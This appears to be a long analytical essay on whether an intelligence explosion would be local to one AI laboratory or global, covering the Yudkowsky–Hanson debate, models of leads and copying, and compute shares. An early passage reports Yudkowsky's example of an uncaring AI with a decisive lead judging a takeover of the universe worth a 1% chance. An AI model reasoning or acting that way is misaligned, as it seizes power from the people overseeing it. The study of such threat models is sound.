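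A second possibility is that one general method improves many skills at once. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to replace a human biologist could learn many other jobs, just as an economy able to make toasters could also make dishwashers. Hanson replied that a single mechanism need not explain why people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, because the tasks may use many of the same parts. He also expected very broad improvements to be rare.

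The later success of general learning methods counts against Hanson here, but it gives only limited support to the case for a local explosion. A method that improves everything inside the laboratory will do the same outside it once somebody leaks it, and a short, general method is easier to leak than thousands of small adjustments. The case for a local explosion is therefore strongest if the crucial method is general and its owner can keep it secret.

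Keeping a technology secret may be worth more than any price the market would pay for it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that has gained a decisive lead and does not care about people. It would get 10 units of value from sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 from successfully taking over the universe. If failure would leave the AI with nothing, trying to take over is the better bet only if the chance of success is above 1%. Hanson worried that this way of thinking could bring about the conflict it describes. Companies can depend on one another if they expect ordinary profit-seeking, but they have to hoard if they expect a total war over the technology.

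A laboratory can also sell the model it finished six months ago and keep the newest one for its own research. It then earns money from the whole economy while its customers stay half a year behind. Hanson's argument holds only if companies sell the improvements themselves or can't stop them from leaking, but a customer who pays for access to a model gets only the use of it.

Yudkowsky also questioned how much "everyone else combined" could achieve. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one person and still cannot do what the person does. A faster or better mind might therefore out-innovate a much larger number of ordinary ones. But the same limit applies to a laboratory that copies its AI, since 100,000 copies also have to wait for one another's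 results. The argument supports a local explosion only if the leading AI is faster or cleverer than the rest of the world's researchers *and their AIs*.

Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if the explosion lasted two years. Hanson answered that if others noticed the AI after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

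### AI that speeds up other work first

Christiano and Hanson both agree that AI will eventually improve AI. But Christiano regards AI research as one kind of work among many and sees no reason why machines should master it long before the others. His rough guess was that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. He also expects machines to take over some parts of an AI research project while people still do the rest, so that progress accelerates over years.

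In 2022, he made this more precise. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. His median estimate was about a trillion.

Christiano thinks progress becomes self-sustaining well before anything dramatic happens, whereas Yudkowsky pictures a chain reaction, in which the world looks fairly normal until an AI crosses the threshold of self-sustaining improvement. In Christiano's account, progress is slow at first because each round of improvement takes a long time, and people can see it speeding up. By the time AI does most of the research, competitors have their own AIs doing research, investors have paid for more data centres, and governments have had time to notice. He therefore considers a takeoff within weeks, or by a small team, very unlikely.

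Some of his critics expect a more sudden change. People developed chemistry, astronomy, economics and the other modern sciences within a few centuries, without evolving a separate ability for each. An AI that became able to do one science might likewise soon be able to do the others, and many discoveries would then arrive together.

Events so far look more like Christiano's account. Companies were already paying for AI systems to write software and answer customers when those systems still led only a small share of AI research. But the change inside laboratories has not been slow, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 show.

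Even if Christiano is right about the order of events, a large company could still pull ahead once AI automates research. He expects a significant share of the profits from AI to go to firms that train large models or own large computing clusters. If AI helps hospitals, banks and farms for several years before it automates research, their spending will pay for the machines that run the automated research, which could let an explosion happen inside one company.

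### Does a society of minds have to span the world?

Hanson argues that a small project cannot keep up with an economy. Evans and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, reach a similar conclusion from the history of intelligence, arguing that it has always grown through groups. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was.

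They think AI continues this series. Language models learn from text that people wrote for one another. The debates inside reasoning models also seem useful. When Evans and colleagues encouraged these debates in two models, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the debates more common. They describe the explosion they expect as "intelligence growing like a city", much as Hanson might.

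If all of this history is correct, it shows that a powerful AI is likely to be a society of some kind, but a society can have one owner. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that faces a hard problem, creates copies of itself, gives each a different task and combines the results. They also mention corporations as groups that act in ways no single member fully controls. A corporation is a plural, social mind in their sense, but it is also one project. People who prepare only for a single machine mind could therefore overlook a dangerous organisation.

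*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that many AI agents could form a fully automated corporation with goals of its own, able to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. In the extreme case, the members would all be copies of one agent and could exchange information much faster than people can. Such a corporation would be a society of minds, but if it outgrew everyone else, its growth would also be a local explosion.

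The human case points the same way. Hanson attributes our success over other primates mostly to culture, which chimpanzees could not copy. The human explosion was therefore thoroughly social, but a barrier to sharing kept it within one species, regardless of how many humans took part.

An explosion would have to be worldwide only if outsiders add something that a company cannot produce for itself. Outsiders might notice errors that a million copies of one model all miss, even after arguing with one another. Customers bring problems that nobody inside the company would have thought of, and scientists elsewhere run experiments that software cannot replace. Such inputs could give a widely connected project an advantage over a closed one, as Hanson's argument about trade implies. However, a company can get many of them by hiring contractors, paying other laboratories for experiments, and learning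 from customers, while keeping the improved system to itself. Each leading laboratory already has its own copy of the world's text, which people everywhere produced.

### How the predictions of 2008 have fared

Neither man predicted events closely. Many of their statements are too vague to score, and their central disagreement, about the explosion itself, is still open. Some of their disagreements about what would come before it have been settled or nearly settled.

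| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was entering facts by hand a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Which would come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Probably emulation | AI |
| Would one system learn many kinds of work? | Yes | Doubtful without many specialised parts | Yes |
| Would AI designs converge, so that improvements carry over? | Not soon | Yes | Largely yes |
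| Would progress depend on much more computing power? | Mostly on better algorithms | Largely | Yes |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Rather little | A great deal | A great deal, so far |

Hanson's clearest mistake was admiring Cyc, a project by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that tried to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky said Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world, and that replacing its English words with random symbols would make this obvious. Essentially nothing in modern AI comes from Cyc, and general learning methods have proved more successful.

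Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about compute. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 might be enough to run a mind of roughly human ability, if someone knew how to program it. But the modern AI boom began in 2012, when researchers used graphics processors to train a much larger neural network than had been practical. For most of the following decade, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Algorithms also improved a great deal, but mostly on machines that no small team could have afforded.

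In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky each ridiculed part of the approach that succeeded. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. The next day, Yudkowsky listed several ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise venture capital, buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain, and run the best available neural network on it. Laboratories have since done something very similar, using most of the public internet as data.

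Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about whether AIs could share what they learn. He expected AI designs to converge as the technology matured, as car designs had, and most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer. Yudkowsky was partly right that separate models cannot simply swap knowledge, but engineers can often transfer much of one model's skill to another by training the second on the first's answers.

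The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is more mixed. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that accumulated human skill is easy to surpass. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. Later general systems learned first from an enormous amount of human writing, which favours Hanson. They now also learn by practising on problems with checkable answers, so human text may matter less in future.

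J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI, described the role of money better than either of them. In a comment on Muehlhauser's page, he recalled predicting about ten years earlier that AI would at some point begin to work well enough for people to notice. Money and talent would then pour into the field, which would speed up the results and attract still more money. He compared this to aviation, which was a hobby for cranks until the Wright brothers demonstrated their aeroplane in France. By the end of the 1920s, there were scheduled international flights. This feedback loop runs through investors and customers, as Hanson would expect, and doesn't depend on a secret insight.

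However, much of the money has gone to a few companies, which weakens Hanson's argument. He had in mind a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and so has to become millions of times more effective. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has 20% of the world's AI compute. If a single well-coordinated rival had the other 80%, the leader would match its output by using its own compute four times as productively. Matching the rest of the world in AI research would not yet give the company control of anything, but a fourfold advantage is much easier to imagine than a millionfold one.

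## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which any gap between the leader and its rivals "could only grow" once AI systems do all AI research. Hanson expected rivals to keep up by trading and copying. Either view can be right, depending on whether the growth rate rises over time and how quickly improvements spread.

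### Two projects on the same curve

Suppose two projects share nothing, and each one's speed depends only on how capable its AI already is, in the same way for both. The follower then repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. The capability gap is the factor by which the leader has improved during that delay. The gap stays the same if capability grows at a constant percentage rate, widens if that rate rises, and shrinks if it falls.

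Exponential growth has a constant rate, so when two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with the American and British economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow this way, it will still be eight times the size in a hundred years.

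In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises along with capability. In the simplest version, a project that doubles its capability improves four times as fast, and its capability after t months is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is its capability at the start and k sets the pace. As t approaches 1/(k·Y₀), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and capability goes to infinity, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

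Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.9, with k = 1/24 per month. The leader's curve goes to infinity at month 24 and the follower's at month 26.7, and the follower is always 2.7 months behind. The table shows how many times as capable the leader is as the follower, under this growth and two slower kinds. In every column, the leader initially improves by about 4% a month.

| Month | Same fixed gain every month | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
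|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 23 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 3.7 |
| 23.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 28 |
| *Lag throughout* | *2.4 months* | *2.5 months* | *2.7 months* |

The gap widens almost entirely at the end. At month 12, the leader has reached 2 and the follower 1.6. At month 23.9, the leader has reached 240 and the follower less than 9. A close race today is therefore weak evidence that the race will stay close.

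A lead can develop even when both projects start equal. If both start at 1 but the follower's k is 10% lower, perhaps because it has fewer computers, the leader is 25 times as capable at month 23.9. In this case the lag also grows, from zero to 2.4 months.

But the same equation favours whichever group pools the most work, which could be one laboratory or all the others together. Forethought points out that countries that trade freely grow as one unit, and the same should hold for laboratories. If three projects that each start at 0.5 share every improvement, and their capabilities add up, they behave like one project that starts at 1.5. Their curve goes to infinity at month 16, eight months before the leader's.

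AI progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort (r) are above 1, so r determines which column of the table applies to AI research.

### Why capability would not reach infinity

The hyperbolic formula treats improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether capability could become infinite. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so infinite capability would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

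The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined such a case in 1985. AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. This result requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough, though not necessarily by half each time. If the tenth round took a tenth of a year, the hundredth a hundredth of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

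Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time close to zero. Engineers might need decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, and researchers need months to design a better way of training a large model. AI could greatly shorten these times, but each probably has a minimum.

A lead can still widen greatly even if capability never becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of an AI whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability always remains finite. If a follower repeats the same path three months later, the leader is 1.7 times as capable as the follower after three months and 9.2 times as capable after a year.

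Ord suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, then settle into exponential growth much faster than before once the generation time stopped falling, and finally level off near a ceiling. This would limit the lead. If the two projects in the table stopped accelerating once their capability doubled every month, the leader would end up 6.3 times as capable as the follower. If they stopped at a doubling every two weeks, it would be about 56 times as capable. Once the leader approached the ceiling, the follower would catch up, assuming both faced the same one. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage during the fast middle period or risk losing it.

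The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly a small advantage can grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much each improvement speeds up later research with how much harder the research becomes. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, a small advantage grows from one cycle to the next, and otherwise it fades. More computers can speed up the work, but they cannot multiply the advantage by more than this ratio in each cycle. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, the advantage doubles every six months at best. The ratio falls as a line of research runs out of easy discoveries, so an explosion could stop until someone found a new approach.

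### What copying does to a lead

Rivals copy one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that followers may find it easier to advance than the leader does, because more data and computing power bring diminishing returns at the frontier, and followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them.

Copying is easier to include if we measure the capability gap in log units, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. A gap of 0.7 log units means the leader is twice as capable, 2.3 means ten times, and 4.6 means a hundred times.

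Suppose the leader's research widens its lead over the follower by 0.10 log units a month, while copying closes 25% of the gap each month. A small gap grows because the follower has little to copy. When the gap reaches 0.4, copying removes 0.10 log units a month, as much as research adds, so the gap stops changing and the leader stays about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. A leader that started out ten times as capable would be only 1.6 times as capable within a year.

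Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the general formula:

resting gap = (ν − a) / δ

Here ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan measures the gap as a distance on a capability index, but the same formula works for log units. Copying alone never puts the follower in front, because nothing is left to copy once the two are level. The follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

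During an intelligence explosion, the leader's monthly gain might be ten times larger. If copying still closed only 25% of the gap each month, the gap would settle at 4 log units, making the leader about 55 times as capable as the follower. If copying also became ten times faster, the leader would again end up 1.5 times as capable. The two sides should therefore be debating whether AI would speed up copying as much as research. AI could help a follower work out how the leader's system was built, but the follower would still need enough computers to train and run its own version.

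Gan applies the model to a follower six months behind that would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the six-month lag because copying slows as the gap closes. In the model, this requires the follower to close about 10.6% of the gap each month and get 81% of its initial progress from copying. With as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgements of the lag and the catch-up time, not from measurements.

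In his model, a pause can also shorten the time needed to close a capability gap, even though the gap itself stays the same. If both projects pause for two years while their computing hardware keeps growing, a follower that then secretly resumed could close the gap in 5.7 months instead of 12.

Some evidence suggests that developers catch up where they are behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares 12 developers across several categories of ability. For each extra point by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next models improved by about 0.48 points more. Some of this may be chance, since a model that happens to score badly in one category will probably be followed by one that scores better anyway. The developers may also have caught up through their own research rather than by copying rivals.

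Copying can produce a global explosion by speeding up the whole field while shrinking the leader's advantage. In Burtsev's model, suppose each of two laboratories has a feedback strength of 0.7 on its own, so that any advantage fades. Suppose each also passes on improvements to the other with a strength of 0.5. For an improvement they share, the two strengths add up to 1.2, which is enough for progress to feed on itself. For a difference between the laboratories, the strengths subtract to 0.2, so a lead fades quickly.

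If each laboratory instead had a strength of 1.1 by itself and passed on only 0.05, the figures would be 1.15 for a shared improvement and 1.05 for a difference. Both laboratories would accelerate, and the leader would still pull away.

Burtsev simulates three laboratories that share freely and three that mostly keep to themselves. The first group takes 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence and the second takes 6.1, even though the first puts in 20% less effort. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are weak evidence that open research would really be faster.

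### RAND's model of two economies

Copying cannot contain a lead that compounds faster than followers can copy. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead would compound that fast. He models two rival economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work that people can. He calls an early lead a *decisive economic advantage* if it keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

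The model follows three gaps, all in log units: x is the gap in the quality of AI technology, z the gap in how widely each economy uses AI, and h the gap in computing hardware. The gap in income is y. Each year they change as follows:

- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + βz
- Use: dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means copying and competition shrink the gap, while a positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster.

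The other terms link the gaps to one another. Wider use provides data and experience that improve the technology (β), and better technology leads to wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term slows the spread of AI when the leader lacks the hardware to run it. In that case, only the AI that the hardware can support improves the technology, so h replaces z in the first equation.

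If hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the technology and use gaps shrink to nothing when two conditions hold:

1. λ₁ + λ₂ < 0
2. λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is always negative. If AI improves itself, λ₁ is positive, so the product λ₁λ₂ is negative and the second condition fails. The condition can also fail when both λs are negative. Copying might shrink the technology gap and competition might shrink the gap in use, but the leader can still pull away if each gap enlarges the other quickly enough. The gaps enlarge each other because better AI attracts more customers, which in turn leads to better AI.

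A hardware shortage slows this loop but can start another, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI and improves it, and so earns more again. With quick investment, the gap grows through this second loop if βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). A chip shortage can therefore help a leader stay ahead if it can buy or build more chips than its rival.

### Two cases by hand

Sytsma gives names and values to several typical cases. In the one he calls the "scaling wall", AI progress runs into limits. In the "development flywheel", AI does not improve itself, but use and quality strongly reinforce each other. With plentiful hardware, one can check both by hand:

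| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 each |
| λ₁ + λ₂ | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| λ₁λ₂ | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| The lead | fades | grows |

When λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the gaps eventually change at a yearly rate of λ₁ + √(βρ). For the scaling wall this rate is about −0.18, so the gaps halve roughly every four years. For the flywheel it is 0.7, so they double every year. The gaps are in log units, so the ratio between leader and follower squares each time the gap doubles. A leader with 1.5 times the follower's income would have about 2.2 times after one year, 5 times after two and 26 times after three.

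No economy could expand its use of AI this fast without running out of hardware. With the flywheel's values for hardware (λ₃ = −0.2, μ = 0.1), the rate falls to about 0.15 once hardware is the limit. The gap still grows, but it takes 4.5 years to double, so the follower has much longer to respond.

Another of Sytsma's cases, the "stable gap", is stable only because hardware is scarce. In this case λ₁λ₂ is 0.0225 and βρ is 0.08, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. With scarce hardware, the lead shrinks, but it takes about 32 years to halve.

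### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, each time with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity, with 500 runs for each combination. He then counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's:

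| Head start | Quick investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, 2,024 runs (51%) reached a 100-fold gap. The lead was bound to fade in only about a fifth of all runs. In the rest, the lead was growing by Sytsma's definition, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. So an unstable balance does not necessarily produce a large gap within a lifetime. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead would grow, but it left more time for the gap to reach 100-fold.

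Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82, 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware and only two through the development flywheel alone, because the flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage. Sytsma's shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives median times of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, though a few runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

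He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combined limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its research and construction. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented such a gap in at most 19% of the runs without self-improving AI and 1% of those with it.

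Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-improving AI offer some support for this, since the strongest denial policy prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted very early. In the other runs, force mattered a great deal. At a fivefold gap, a weak version of the policy succeeded in 30% of cases and a strong one in 93%. The strong version did about equally well over a range of early starting points.

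The model also leaves out the most obvious reason to act early, which is that a follower that waits might become too poor or weak to carry out the policy at all. In the model, the size of a lead has no effect on whether it will grow, because after the head start, doubling every gap also doubles the speed at which every gap changes. A policy that makes the system stable will eventually close a gap of any size, while any other policy will only delay the leader. Acting early helps in the simulations for a weaker reason, which is that the follower only has to keep the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

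### How much the assumed ranges matter

The share of Sytsma's runs that reach a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the ranges he chose, although he writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". He draws λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight start with self-improving AI. Given his ranges for the other values, the lead grows in all of these runs, whether or not hardware is scarce.

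The remaining runs also favour the leader when hardware is plentiful. Sytsma draws β and ρ from 0 to 1 and acknowledges having no evidence to narrow that range. βρ averages 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ averages only about 0.03 in these runs, so about 86% of them would diverge if hardware never ran short.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had self-improving AI, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without it, only about 5% did. The overall figure of 51% therefore depends mostly on how often Sytsma assumed that AI would improve itself faster than rivals could copy it. The 5% supports his claim that a leader could pull away without self-improving AI, but suggests that this would be unusual even under generous assumptions about β and ρ.

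The upper limit of 0.50 is doubtful too. Sytsma starts from AI software that improves by 1.4 log units a year and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 log units a year. He assumes that half of this matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the advantage remains after copying, which leaves about 0.53. This is how much the lead grows each year, so it belongs with the fixed advantages in φ, where it would multiply the leader's advantage by about 1.7 every year. Using it as λ₁ instead makes the yearly gain proportional to the existing gap, so a leader 4 log units ahead would gain another 2 in a year. Self-improving AI could produce such a feedback, but the calculation does not show how strong it would be.

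Sytsma also keeps the strength of copying constant however far ahead the leader gets, though a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. He notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, leads would grow in fewer cases, and the leads that grow without limit in his model would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

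## Whether one laboratory has everything the process needs

Most of the runaway leads in Sytsma's simulations came from AI that improves itself. One laboratory could run such a process alone only if it had enough researchers, computers, and data, and enough time to train each new model. Laboratories already have some of these and buy or rent the rest.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data, which lead to better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and the AI that runs on them designs better chips still. In the chip production loop, robots build factories that make more chips, and these chips run AI that designs better robots.

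They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely digital and laboratories can study their own work in detail. Chip research would probably take longer, since much of the expertise is inside other companies, where people learn it by apprenticeship. AI would still be improving software when it began to improve chips, so the gains from both would add up.

| Loop | What AI would take over | Main delay | Who has to take part | Odds of acceleration |
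|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at an AI laboratory | About 3 months to train a new model | One laboratory with enough chips | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | About 75% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | Industry in much of the world, perhaps including China and the Gulf states | About 90% |

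The last column gives their rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in that row and the rows above it. The odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

A laboratory could run the software loop by itself, but to improve chips it would need the companies that make them. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC uses. A laboratory with superhuman engineers might design its own chips, but another company would still have to make them. Chip production also requires mines, power stations and builders, which no laboratory has of its own.

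The odds rise as more of the world takes part. If they are accurate, software alone would not be enough in four of every nine cases where AI progress eventually accelerates.

An explosion could also begin in a laboratory and then need the rest of the world to continue. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software rapidly becomes about a thousand times as efficient and then stalls until people build better chips and more factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI speeds up chipmaking so much that progress hardly pauses.

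### Whether software could accelerate by itself

Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory whose stock of chips is fixed. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. They will find more improvements, but the remaining ones will be harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger. Each doubling of research effort doubles the quality of the software r times, so at r = 2 it quadruples the quality. Each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

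Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from past research. They work with Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI progress. They compared the number of published papers, their measure of effort, with how quickly algorithms had improved. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% range was 1.1 to 3.2 for language models but extended well below 1 for the other two fields.

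Chan and colleagues calculate what these estimates would mean for the pace of progress. They use the formula

growth rate of A = c·A^(λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and r is λ/β. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A then makes the growth rate 1.31 times as high, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, and the ninth takes about two weeks. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start, and what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. A rival that followed the same path three months later would by then have software about a fourteenth as good.

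This calculation assumes that nothing else limits progress and uses an optimistic estimate of how well researchers work in parallel. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues say that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

The estimates also describe a whole field, in which researchers borrow ideas from everywhere. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea inspired by work on computer vision. A laboratory that stopped learning from outsiders would have to come up with such ideas itself, though it would at least have many AI researchers to work on them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that an expert-level AI cost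 no more to run than today's models.

### How strong the loop is now

The formula applies only after AI has taken over all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress could sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

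By their estimates, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. They take r to be about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, a 7-point gain therefore has to roughly triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points. Its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high, but even if it were right, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9%. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

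The threshold depends on r, and would be about 11% per point if r were 1.4, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The effect of each point also seems to be growing. In a note about the paper published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

Progress could also sustain itself with outside help, if revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this requires the strengths of all the loops to add up to more than 1. At 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the loops that run through money would have to add more than about 0.4. One company could still be at the centre of such an explosion and gain the most from it, but could not carry it out alone or in secret.

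### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at frontier laboratories. If the number of AI researchers grows while compute stays fixed, then under a standard economic assumption only a third of r remains. Their estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. When they measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead of published papers, their central figures gave an r of about 0.96 even before this reduction.

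A laboratory might avoid this problem if its AI researchers could plan experiments so well that they needed fewer of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily researchers could replace compute at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers and compute can easily replace each other and below 1 if they cannot. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

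But laboratories may need larger experiments as their models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments each laboratory could run at close to the size of the largest models, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero. If that estimate is right, extra researchers would be nearly useless without extra experiments. Software could still accelerate if improvements became easier to find over time, but Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

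The estimate of −0.10 has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, although the model is meant to show how that number relates to the number of researchers. The estimate of 2.58 is not strong evidence either, because there are only 27 observations from four companies.

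Even if compute limits research, the limit could be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days.

Some software improvements also work well only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithms might have improved half as fast if training compute had not grown. This would halve the average r from about 1.4 to 0.7.

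Compute is the limit most likely to make a laboratory depend on others. If the laboratory's AI researchers need ever more compute, it has to wait for the chip industry to supply more chips, and the explosion is no longer driven by software alone. If they can manage with the chips they have, the laboratory only needs to keep control of those chips.

### Who has the compute

At the end of 2025, no laboratory had more than a small part of the world's AI compute. The table shows the amounts that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives for five leading laboratories, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The shares assume that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide.

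| Laboratory | Compute (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

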